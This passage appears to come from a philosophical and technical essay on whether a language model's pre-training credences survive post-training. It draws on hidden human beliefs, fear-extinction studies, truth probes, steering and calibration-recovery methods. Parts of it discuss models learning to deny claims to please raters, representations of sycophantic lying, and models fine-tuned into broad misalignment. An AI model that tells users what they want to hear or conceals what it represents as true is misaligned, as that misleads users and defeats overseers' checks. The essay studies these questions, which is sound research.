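A woman in such a country has a credence of 0.05 in the published harvest figures. She praises the figures at work. At home she tells her sister that officials invented them, and she buys extra flour before the shops run out. She also infers that the minister of agriculture will soon lose his job. Her public speech fits a high credence, but nearly everything else fits 0.05. A dispositionalist will say that she still disbelieves the figures. Even without a sister to confide in, she would have her private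 thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar reply to liberal dispositionalists about a Muscovite who opposes Stalin's purges. They hold that his inner speech and the disapproval he feels are at least as much a part of his belief as his readiness to speak up in a different political climate.

A representationalist will agree that the woman's disbelief persists, because the state behind it keeps its content, its strength and almost all of its functional role. We therefore can't use her case to choose between the two criteria.

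Kuran uses hidden opinions to explain why regimes that look secure can collapse quickly. In his model, each person has a threshold, the amount of public opposition needed before they join in. Suppose ten citizens all dislike their government. One will protest alone, and the rest will join when the number of protesters reaches 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 respectively. With these thresholds, nobody joins the first protester. But if one of the two people waiting for a second protester becomes a little braver and needs only one, the protest grows step by step to nine people, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

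Anyone who could listen in the citizens' kitchens could already hear their opinions. Kuran also argues that concealment can change private opinion. When people stop voicing an objection in public, others no longer hear it, and an idea that was dangerous to express can become one that hardly anybody thinks of. After many years of hearing nothing else, the woman who praises the harvest figures might come to half accept them. Concealing a belief is different from replacing it, but concealment can gradually lead to replacement.

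A forced recantation is harder to interpret because the person explicitly retracts the belief, often with no one to confide in. Thomas Cranmer, the Protestant Archbishop of Canterbury, signed several recantations as a prisoner under the Catholic queen Mary I. He was supposed to repeat them in public on 21 March 1556, the day of his execution, but he withdrew them instead. At the stake, he put the hand that had signed them into the fire first.

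Catholic scholars had argued with Cranmer for weeks, and historians disagree about whether he meant some of what he signed. He withdrew the recantations when honesty was unlikely to save him, and gave up whatever comfort a Catholic death might have offered, which suggests that he had believed the same things all along. He may have denied his beliefs while still praying and reasoning in accordance with them, in which case they persisted by both criteria. But he may instead have been persuaded for a time and then changed his mind again, in which case, by both criteria, they lapsed and came back. His final speech is consistent with both accounts, so deciding between them would require knowing what he thought and did in his cell.

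### Scientific ideas and the intuitions beneath them

Something can persist under a newer belief without anyone hiding it. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, describe beliefs as states that, when things go well, govern our actions and fit what we consciously acknowledge. The woman who distrusts the harvest figures has a belief of this kind, since she lies only to other people. In studies of how people learn science, the mismatch appears to be within the person, between what governs their actions and what they consciously acknowledge.

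Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten subject areas, with equal numbers of true and false statements among the 20 in each. Half of the 200 had the same truth value in science and in children's naive theories. For example, rocks are composed of matter on either view. The other half had different truth values, such as the statement that air is composed of matter, which is true according to science, though children tend to think of air as empty space. If learning science had erased the naive theories, students should have found the two kinds of statement about equally easy.

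In every subject, students were less accurate and slower when science and the naive theory disagreed. The delay was statistically significant in eight of the ten subjects. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Subject | Correct when the theories agree | Correct when they disagree | Extra time when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 404 ms |
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 600 ms |
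| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 102 ms |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 243 ms |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 172 ms |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 151 ms |

The delays were significant in every subject except inheritance and mechanics. When Shtulman and Valcarcel left out wrong answers, the delay in mechanics became significant too. They also report a longer delay in subjects that people learn late, such as evolution (507 milliseconds), than in subjects people learn early (375 milliseconds). However, their averages for the individual subjects imply a delay of only about 300 milliseconds for the late ones, so this contrast may be unreliable.

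The better-known version of the study is their 2012 paper, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*. According to Scientific American, it used 150 students and 200 statements of the same two kinds. Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* reports Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" the earlier intuitions. The mask would have to be intrinsic, since the same person has both the knowledge and the intuition.

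That conclusion is too strong for some topics. On the disputed statements about evolution and mechanics, the students did no better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Shtulman and Valcarcel acknowledge that many of them may never have accepted the scientific theory. If so, those students still hold the old belief, with no newer one laid over it.

The later experiments use better-understood science. Shtulman and Young (2023), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, gave 138 undergraduates 240 statements about life and matter, then a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two topics, then 240 more statements. The tutorials explained the scientific principles and the usual mistakes. Students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the topic they had studied rose from 81% to 92%, and the accuracy gap between these and intuitive statements shrank from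 10 percentage points to 4. Students also became faster, but the extra time they needed for counterintuitive statements fell only from 138 to 101 milliseconds. It fell as much in the topic they had not studied, which suggests that practice was responsible. In another experiment, with 100 students, scientific diagrams shown between the statements improved accuracy slightly and had no overall effect on speed.

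This result is relevant to post-training because a short course of instruction changed people's answers but left the delay, a sign of their earlier way of thinking, almost unchanged. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* (Young and Shtulman, 2020) studies the same tension in children, and Shtulman and Young report that instruction also made children more accurate but no faster. Science professors show the delay as well, though Shtulman and Young warn that the tests covered many fields outside each professor's own. *Core intuitions about persons co-exist and interfere with acquired Christian beliefs* (Barlev, 2015) extended the method to religion in three experiments, using statements on which Christian teaching about God conflicts with ordinary intuitions about persons.

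An unusual subject can also cause a delay, even without an old belief. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, because penguins are unusual birds. Few people ever believed that penguins weren't birds. Bacteria and air are similarly unusual examples of things that need nutrients and of matter, respectively. Shtulman and Young used the same predicates for both kinds of statement, which controls for the difficulty of the predicate but not for how typical the subject is.

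Other evidence supports the claim that people retain these intuitions. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites brain-imaging studies in which areas involved in inhibition are more active when people reason about such statements. It's plausible, as the paper suggests, that people are inhibiting the intuitive response, but hard questions may also require more control in general. More strikingly, adults with Alzheimer's disease accept explanations that young children accept and healthy adults reject, such as that trees exist so that animals can have shade. The disease may have uncovered a theory the patients had kept since childhood, or it may have destroyed enough knowledge that they invented a childlike explanation afresh.

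Even if the intuitions survive, they may not be beliefs. A student who answers correctly 92% of the time, is confident in her answer and would bet on it fits the dispositional pattern for the scientific belief. Her hesitation and occasional slips make the fit imperfect, and a student who slipped more often might have an in-between belief. Representationalists can say that an older state remains and slows her down, but this gives the state a much smaller functional role than a belief has. Similarly, the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who have measured them, but we don't say that those people believe the lines are unequal.

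Few children have ever considered whether foam has weight or robots need nutrients, so it is also doubtful that they held any particular belief that could survive into adulthood. Adults seem to retain a way of arriving at answers, such as treating only things that can be seen or touched as material. The model may likewise retain a way of arriving at 0.70 rather than the credence itself, but experimenters could not learn much about this by timing its answers. A standard language model runs the same number of layers to produce each token, so a single-token answer takes no longer when two tendencies inside the network conflict.

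### Extinguished fear and its return

Psychologists have found ways to test whether an animal's old learning survives new training. In a typical experiment by Mark Bouton and his colleagues, a rat in one chamber hears a tone before each of several electric shocks, and soon the tone alone makes it stop pressing a lever for food. The experimenters then move the rat to a second chamber, with a different smell and floor, and play the tone without the shock until the rat stops reacting to it. Psychologists call this extinction. When the rat returns to the first chamber, the tone frightens it again, even without further shocks.

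Bouton calls the return of the response renewal. It also occurs, usually less strongly, when researchers test the rat in a third chamber where it has had neither kind of training. If extinction had erased the link between tone and shock, changing the chamber should not bring the fear back. Bouton proposes that the original link remains and the rat learns a second, inhibitory link, which depends much more than the first on the chamber where the rat learned it. Debora Vansteenwegen and colleagues found renewal in people in 2005, using room lighting as the context and sweating as the measure of fear.

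Extinction does not always work in this way. In 2007 Jee Hyun Kim and Rick Richardson reported that extinguished fear did not return in rats about 16 days old but did return in rats a week older. The younger rats may have lost the original learning. In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported that people's fear also did not return if they were reminded of the original training shortly before extinction, but Chalkia and colleagues did not find this effect in a preregistered replication in 2020. The rat results are more relevant here because they suggest that the same procedure can make two animals equally calm while leaving the old learning intact in only one.

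For Bouton's adult rats, a representationalist can count the surviving link as a retained state. A dispositionalist can say that the rats never lost the disposition to react in the first chamber, which could not show while they were in the second. The two criteria agree again, if a fearful reaction to a tone involves anything like a credence.

We can also describe the rats without supposing that they have a hidden belief. A rat might expect a shock after the tone with a probability of 0.90 in the first chamber and 0.05 in the second. Both numbers are reasonable, given what has happened in each place. Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) model extinction this way. In their model, the animal infers that a different unobserved cause is at work in the second chamber, so what it learns there does not overwrite what it learned in the first.

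This description fits a language model less well. A tone can precede a shock in one room and not in another, but where Napoleon died doesn't depend on whether the question comes in a chat window or a newspaper article. If a model gives p a probability of 0.70 in one format and 0.05 in the other, the two numbers can't both be accurate credences about p, though they might both be accurate estimates of what different kinds of text contain.

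### Where trained models differ from people

Someone who hides a belief usually does so for a reason, and the hiding depends on the belief. A woman who praises harvest figures she distrusts has to remember her distrust to know when to be careful. She can stop pretending when the danger passes, or briefly with a friend she trusts. A model that post-training has taught to deny p may not be hiding a belief in this way. It can output "no" without using any state that represents p as probable, much as someone can learn the responses in a foreign church service without knowing what they mean. Its old answer often returns because a developer or an experimenter has changed something, not because the model has decided to speak freely.

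Threats work on people by giving them a reason to speak differently. Mary's officials could imprison Cranmer and argue with him, but they could not directly alter whatever in his brain carried his beliefs, so he was still able to conceal them. Post-training changes the weights themselves. The same round of training can alter the state that carried the 0.70, the processes that use it in inference, and the link from both to the answer, and it may leave no mechanism that conceals the old credence. Extinction is a closer comparison in this respect because it also changes the learner, and even then the old learning seems to survive in some animals and not in others.

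The human cases also depend heavily on private settings, such as the citizen's kitchen, Cranmer's cell, and even an X-worlder's thoughts. In each, the belief still guides what the person does or thinks when nobody hostile is watching. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer may not be equivalent to these settings, because post-training can shape it as well as the answer. A model that has learned to deny p may deny it in both.

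An experimenter could look for a private setting among tasks that post-training hardly touched, such as continuing an old newspaper report, writing a program whose output depends on p, or choosing between bets that never mention p. If the model's programs and bets still reflected a credence of about 0.70 in p, those tasks would be something like the citizen's kitchen. The newspaper report would be weaker evidence, because the model might be playing the role of a journalist of the time. If no task revealed the earlier credence, the model would no longer resemble the frightened citizen.

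## Whether the internal signal for truth survives post-training

If the old credence of 0.70 doesn't show up in any of the model's answers, bets or programs, an experimenter can still look for it in the model's activations with a truth probe. Probes trained on a base model often keep working after post-training. This finding is well supported for simple facts, but it concerns how the network marks statements in general as true or false. A credence is an attitude to one proposition, so the finding gives less support than it seems to for the view that credences survive.

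### Building a probe and testing it

Du and colleagues use one of the simplest kinds of probe. They run many true and false statements through the model, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activation at one layer on the last token of each statement. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the last token is the first that can reflect the whole statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, each such activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. The truth direction t is a difference between two averages:

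t = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements).

A new statement with activation h gets the score σ(h·t). Here h·t is the sum of the products of matching numbers in h and t, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as "true".

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, measured from the overall average. If true statements average (1, 0.5) and false ones (−1, −0.5), then t is (2, 1). A statement with activation (0.4, 0.05) has h·t = 0.85 and a score of 0.70. The size of this score depends partly on the units, even though it looks like a credence. Doubling every activation would quadruple h·t and raise the score to 0.97 without changing which statements count as true.

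A probe might in principle find a pattern that the model never learned, because it can combine 4,096 numbers to fit its training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then ranked a true statement about animals above a false one in 50 to 58% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. With the real weights, all four ranked every pair correctly, so the truth direction comes from pre-training.

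Experimenters test whether the model uses the information by changing the activation and seeing how the answer changes, a method called steering. Du and colleagues replace the activation h with h + t to push a statement towards "true", or with h − t to push it towards "false". They then measure how far the push shifts P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the probabilities of the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a fraction of the largest possible shift. For example, if the difference for false statements rises from −0.80 to 0.64, it has risen by 1.44 out of a possible 1.80, an effect of 0.80.

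### What carries over from base to post-trained model

Du and colleagues first asked where the model stores facts. They took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and copied one activation at a time from the true statement's run into the false statement's run. If copying an activation pushed the answer towards "TRUE", that layer and token contributed to the model's knowledge. The maps of these contributions for Llama-3.1-8B before and after full post-training correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements, including one set drawn from data used in post-training.

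The method failed for a version of another model, Mistral-7B, on negated statements about Spanish words. That version usually called false statements true, so the copying showed little. Du and colleagues also rescaled each map to its own highest and lowest values, so the maps show where the influential activations are but not whether their influence weakened overall.

The table gives the results of the probe and steering tests on the fully post-trained Llama model. In each row, the probes and directions come from the other five sets of statements.

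| Test statements | Accuracy of its own probe | Accuracy of the base model's probe | Effect of its own direction | Effect of the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
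| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The two probes differ by at most about 4 percentage points, and the base model's direction shifts the post-trained model's answers about as well as that model's own direction does. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, and the largest difference was just under 5 points.

When whole activations were copied from the base model into the post-trained model, they almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations of knowledge still work after post-training, which also develops new ones. This shows that the post-trained model can respond to the old state when an experimenter supplies it, but not that the model still produces that state by itself when it reads p.

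### A shared code and a particular credence

A shared truth direction means that both models represent truth in much the same way, at least for statements like these. They can still disagree about p, just as two thermometers with the same scale can show different temperatures.

The averages in the table could easily hide such a disagreement. Suppose a test has 1,000 statements, half of them true, and post-training reverses the model's verdict on ten. Even if the probe's output flips for all ten, its accuracy changes by at most one percentage point. The direction t also hardly moves, because each true statement contributes only 1/500 of the average for true statements. The state for p could go from log odds of 0.85 (a credence of 0.70) to −2.94 (a credence of 0.05) without visibly affecting Du and colleagues' results.

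Accuracy also doesn't measure strength, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "true". Post-trained models are known to differ from base models in confidence, so a shared direction evidently does not guarantee equal strength. Post-training is also unlikely to change a model's view of where Paris is, but more likely to change how the model treats a claim that raters find unwelcome.

For claims of that kind, post-training may change even the model's internal code for truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that post-training substantially reorganises truth representations and moves the representation of sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, further from those of other types of truth. This need not contradict the result of Du and colleagues, who tested plain facts, but it makes their result a poor guide to a p that the model has learned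 to deny in order to please people.

A different code would not show that the credence was lost, either, because post-training could have moved the 0.70 to a new direction without changing its functional role. A surviving code is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a surviving credence, although it makes the credence much easier to look for.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

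Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that probes find truth in the first place. They trained small neural networks as probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, then tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes classified 69 to 97% of ordinary statements correctly. But on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell from above 80% to around 40%, which is worse than guessing. Even after they added the original statements and some negated ones on another subject to the training set, accuracy on negations reached only 53 to 63%.

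They conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. Better data cannot remove every such feature, since settled truths also tend to be commonly believed and socially acceptable to assert. Social acceptability is a particular problem when studying post-training, because the score for p from a probe that tracks it could fall when raters dislike p, even if the model's credence hasn't changed.

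Probes trained without labels have a related problem. Burns and colleagues' method trains a probe to score a statement and its negation. It rewards the probe when the two scores add up to 1, and penalises it by the square of the lower score. The penalty is 0.16 for scores of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for scores of 0.99 and 0.01. The method therefore pushes every score towards 0 or 1, whatever the model's confidence. On Levinstein and Herrmann's data, the probes also learned only to detect which sentence contained the negation.

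Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who makes excellent predictions by reversing the stock tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle, however, believes his own tips and invests accordingly. A probe can likewise derive correct verdicts from a model's activations even when those verdicts play no part in the model's own processing. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein later included the model's use of a representation among their four conditions for calling it belief-like.

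### What later experiments have answered

The failure on negations depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes at layers 4 to 10 classified such statements almost perfectly but got nearly all of their negations wrong. By the middle layers, the probes classified both well. Early layers mostly encode a signal that reverses when a sentence contains "not", and a signal for truth itself becomes dominant in later layers.

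This cannot fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, since they read the last few layers of their model. Their results may differ because they used an older model or more flexible probes. The finding is relevant to Du and colleagues, who took their Llama truth direction from layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals about equally strong. None of the six sets in Du and colleagues' probe test consists of negated statements, so part of what carries over may be a signal for whether a city and a country belong together.

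In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) provides direct evidence of such a signal. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes trained on these statements separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but some of the models' own answers were poor. The table converts Laubrock's sensitivity scores for two models into how often each ranked a true negation above a false one.

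| Method of ranking | OLMo 2 base | OLMo 2 after fine-tuning | Apertus base | Apertus after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 71% | 99% | 27% | over 99% |
| A probe trained on sentences without "not" | 18% | 69% | 16% | 98% |

In both base models, the probe trained on simple sentences usually ranked false negations above true ones. It evidently tracked whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not", much as Levinstein and Herrmann feared. The models still contained information about truth, but in a form that this probe missed and that the models used poorly when answering. Instruction tuning then corrected the answers.

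Laubrock also copied activations between the models to find out where the repair took place. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for the statement into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never produced more than 23%, and most of the change was in the tokens after the statement. So the same kind of training can change how one model represents a statement but mainly change how another uses its representation, and a changed answer alone would not distinguish the two.

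Later work has not produced a probe that works for every kind of truth. Poulis and colleagues' probes for simple facts handled negations and two facts joined by "and", but did badly when a statement required counting how many of five cities were in Germany. Instructions can make models' truth signals more alike across tasks, but no experiment can rule out every other property that coincides with truth and that a probe might be detecting instead. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) acknowledge in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that their probes may track something like coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

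Steering partly answers the objection about the uncle, since Du and colleagues and Mendozza and Søgaard both found that it changes behaviour, but it does not always work. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes probes on Qwen 2.5 7B that distinguished hazardous from benign cases almost perfectly. Steering the model along a truthfulness direction at normal strength corrected 5 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but made it miss 5 of the 65 it had caught. A random direction did about as well. At ten times the strength, steering corrected 19 and made it miss 4. The truthfulness direction was only moderately aligned with the one that detected hazards, so this is not a clean test of whether the model used the hazard direction. It does show that accurate detection does not guarantee control of the answer.

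### When the truth direction rotates

Comparing p before and after post-training is harder still if the truth direction has rotated, because a probe trained before post-training still measures activations along the old direction. If the angle between the old and new directions is θ, the probe detects only a fraction cos θ of any difference along the new one, which is 82% at 35 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees.

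Suppose the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.35 and the model still encodes p at log odds of 0.85 along the new one. If nothing else affects the reading, the old probe reads 0.30, which converts to a score of 0.57. The credence seems to have weakened although it has not. The old probe can also miss a real change. If the state for p has fallen to −2.94 along the new direction, the old probe should read about −1.03. But if post-training has also shifted all activations by 1.88 along the old direction, perhaps because of a change in tone, the probe's score will still be 0.70.

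Good accuracy does not rule out these mistakes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied probes for harmful requests, which raise the same geometrical problem. In the successors of four base models, the relevant direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet on the main test, the old probes' chance of ranking a harmful request above a harmless one changed by less than 3 percentage points. Shrinking every score by the same factor would preserve the ranking but change any credence an experimenter read off the scores.

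Truth directions can rotate further. Sturgeon and colleagues found cosines of 0.35 to 0.58 between old and new directions in three models that fine-tuning on bad medical advice had made broadly misaligned. Training a model to play a historical figure gave a cosine of 0.97, though at an earlier layer. In the misaligned Qwen 3 8B, they measured how far false statements denying historical atrocities had moved towards "true", on a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one. The movement was 0.16 with a retrained probe and 0.52, about three times as large, with the old probe.

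Retraining the probe accounts for the rotation, but the new probe is fitted to whatever now separates true from false statements, so it may succeed by using a signal that post-training created. A better check is to keep the old direction, recalibrate its scale on statements whose status should not have changed, and compare the result with a retrained probe.

### What a probe would have to show about p

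The representational criterion first requires that the model's internal state for p still represent p as true, or as false, as it did before post-training. The experimenter should leave p out of the probe's training set, because a probe trained on p with the label "false" may just learn that label. The prompt must also stay the same, because Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction for a bare statement was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statement when it followed a request to judge it. If the old and retrained probes both place p on the "true" side across several wordings, and its negation on the "false" side, the model probably still represents p as true.

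The state's strength must survive too. Since the scale of h·t is arbitrary, an experimenter could score statements by σ(a + b h·t), choosing a and b so that the scores match the base model's bets on many uncertain propositions. After post-training, the experimenter would need to refit a and b on propositions that the training was not expected to affect. If p scored 0.70, the state would have kept its strength. If p scored 0.55, the model would still represent p as more likely true than false, but with much less confidence.

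Finally, the state must still affect what the model infers. Du and colleagues' steering test changes the model's verdict on the statement it has just read, which need not involve any inference. A stronger test would have the model read the sentence p, with no sign of whether it is true, and then ask about the related proposition q. The old credence in p implies an answer near 0.69, and the new one implies about 0.24. If the model answered near 0.69, and pushing the state for p down to 0.05 lowered the answer to about 0.24 while equally large pushes in random directions did not, the model would be using that state in its reasoning. But if the answer was 0.24 from the start and no push along the truth direction changed it, the probe would have found a retained state that the model no longer reasons with. That state could still count as the model's credence only on Lewis's lenient view.

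## How post-training changes confidence and whether the old values can be recovered

Post-training can change a model's confidence in its verdicts without changing the verdicts, usually by making the model overconfident. Engineers can often undo much of this change, sometimes by using the post-trained model's own activations, but that doesn't mean the model still had its old credences.

### From calibrated base models to overconfident chatbots

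In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's larger base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. Versions trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise the researchers, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever gets the most reward. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

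Developers have since stopped publishing such comparisons. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Current evidence therefore comes mainly from smaller models with published weights.

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.93 and 70 of them are right, the gap is 23 percentage points.

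*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their post-trained versions. It measures confidence by the probabilities each model gave to the four answer letters on MMLU. The average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 6.2 points for the base models. It was 19.3 points for the post-trained models with the same plain prompt and 22.0 with the chat format, so most of the increase came from the training rather than the format. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the post-trained models were overconfident. The error rose much less in the largest Llama model (from 5.7 to 10.9 points) than in the smallest Gemma model (from 6.2 to 42.1).

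The kind of post-training matters too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three models descended from Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One explanation is that learning to predict example text rewards accurate probabilities, whereas learning from preferences rewards only the preferred answer. But Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that training on examples had already damaged OLMo 2's calibration, and that later stages increased its calibration error on trivia questions from 16 to 21 points.

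Post-training can also encourage confident wording directly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model, a network that stands in for human raters during RLHF, gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, statements with an expression of certainty 0.8, and statements with an expression of doubt −1.9. A model trained on such scores would learn to avoid hedging regardless of its evidence. Even at the maximum temperature, the language models in the study preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt.

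### What a change of temperature can undo

The probabilities of answers are easier to repair than the wording. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored calibration on three different tests by setting the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the scores from which the model computes its probabilities by 2.5. On a yes-or-no question, this divides the log odds of "yes" by the same number. They warned, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could fix.

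A credence of 0.70 has log odds of 0.85. If post-training triples this to 2.54, the expressed credence becomes 0.93, and a temperature of 3 brings back 0.70. The same tripling turns 0.30 into 0.07 and 0.90 into 0.999, and leaves 0.50 where it was. Rescaling keeps credences in the same order and never moves one across 0.5. (With three or more options, it can push the leading answer above 0.5, but it can't change which answer leads.)

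Rescaling therefore can't explain the fall from 0.70 to 0.05 in the running example. A temperature of 3 would raise 0.05 only to 0.27. Restoring 0.70 would take a temperature of about −3.5, which would also reverse the model's verdict on every other proposition. Adding 3.79 to the log odds would restore p to 0.70, but it would also raise to 0.70 every proposition that the base model had already held at 0.05. To recover the old values, an engineer would first have to know which verdicts post-training had reversed.

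Under the standard formula for RLHF, training adds the difference in reward between "yes" and "no", divided by β, to the old log odds. It would therefore rescale every credence's log odds by a factor of three only if that difference were always 2β times the old log odds. Something like this could happen on average if the base model is well calibrated and raters know the answers, because raters will then mostly reward answers that already had a high probability. It won't happen for a claim that has a high probability under the base model but that raters dislike.

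Even for ordinary questions, one multiplier is only an approximation. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, got better results by predicting a separate temperature for each token, since RLHF does not distort all tokens equally.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found a more basic division between questions where post-training changes the model's answer and questions where it doesn't. They converted the activations at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version into probabilities for the MMLU answers. When the two models chose the same final answer, their intermediate probabilities were also similar, and mainly the final confidence had risen. When they chose different answers, the probabilities stayed close through the early layers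 and then diverged sharply at a middle layer. The two models disagree in the running example, so the change there probably involves more than an exaggerated final step.

Luo and colleagues then used both kinds of question to choose a single temperature for the post-trained model. This reduced its calibration error from 10.8 to 2.9 points, and a temperature chosen using the correct answers reduced it to 1.5. But no temperature changes which answer a model prefers, so a model can become almost perfectly calibrated while every verdict that post-training reversed stays reversed.

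Networks also have something like a built-in temperature control. Entropy neurons, in the last layers, have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. They work through a step that normalises the activations, and so scale all the token scores up or down together. Post-training could have made models overconfident by altering these neurons. Du and colleagues tested this in Llama and Mistral models by picking out the ten neurons in the last layer that best fitted the description. Largely the same neurons qualified before and after post-training, with very similar weight statistics, and Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons don't explain the change in confidence. The result rules out a wholesale replacement of these neurons, but it is weaker evidence that they play no part in the change, because earlier layers could activate them more or less strongly than before.

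### How BaseCal recovers the base model's confidence

Tan and colleagues offer two methods for recovering the old confidence values. The simpler one gives the post-trained model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. If those were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the confidence would be 0.70. This method recovers nothing from the post-trained model, since it calculates the confidence using the base model, which is still available.

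Their other method, BaseCal-Proj, starts from the post-trained model's activations:

1. The post-trained model answers up to 10,000 training questions. Nobody needs to mark the answers.
2. Both models process the same questions and answers, and the engineer records their final-layer activations at each token. Call these h for the post-trained model and g for the base model.
3. The engineer fits a matrix M and a vector c so that Mh + c is as close as possible to g, measured by the average squared distance.
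4. For a new question, the engineer computes Mh + c from the post-trained model's activations and feeds the result into the base model's output layer, which converts it into token probabilities. The average probability of the tokens in the answer is the recovered confidence.

The method therefore needs the base model's activations to fit M and c. After that, the only part of the base model it needs is the output layer. The table shows expected calibration error, in percentage points, on two sets of questions with short written answers.

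| Post-trained model and questions | Its own confidence | BaseCal-Proj | Asking the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 17.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 34.1 | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, TriviaQA | 21.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 45.3 | 24.9 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 55.6 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B, Natural Questions | 44.0 | 27.1 | 23.0 |

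Across the study's five sets of questions, BaseCal-Proj cut the average error from 37 points to 19, close to the 16 points achieved by asking the base model itself. But the base model's confidence is still not well calibrated on Natural Questions, so recovering it does not guarantee accurate confidence.

The projection also worked on questions unlike those used to fit it. When Tan and colleagues fitted it on one set and tested it on another, the average error was almost the same as when both came from the same set. It is therefore unlikely that M simply memorised the base model's confidence in particular questions. A temperature fitted to marked answers did about 9 points worse on new sets.

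It is less clear how much the projection does beyond rescaling. Dividing every activation by three is a linear map, and with a shared output layer it would have the same effect as a temperature of 3. An earlier method, DACA, fits one temperature to make the post-trained model's probabilities match the base model's on questions where the two agree. On MMLU, the only set where Tan and colleagues could compare the methods, DACA and BaseCal-Proj both had an average error of about 5.8 points. So for multiple-choice questions, the projection may mostly be undoing a change of scale.

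Calibration error also can't show that each old credence has been recovered. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model which always reports 0.70 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A recovery method could therefore produce perfect calibration while erasing every difference between propositions the base model rated nearly certain and those it rated doubtful. Tan and colleagues also plot 2,500 examples in which the projected activations lie near the base model's, which is evidence of a closer match. But to establish recovery for p, an engineer would have to compare the recovered value for p with the base model's 0.70.

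### Recoverable by an engineer or held by the model

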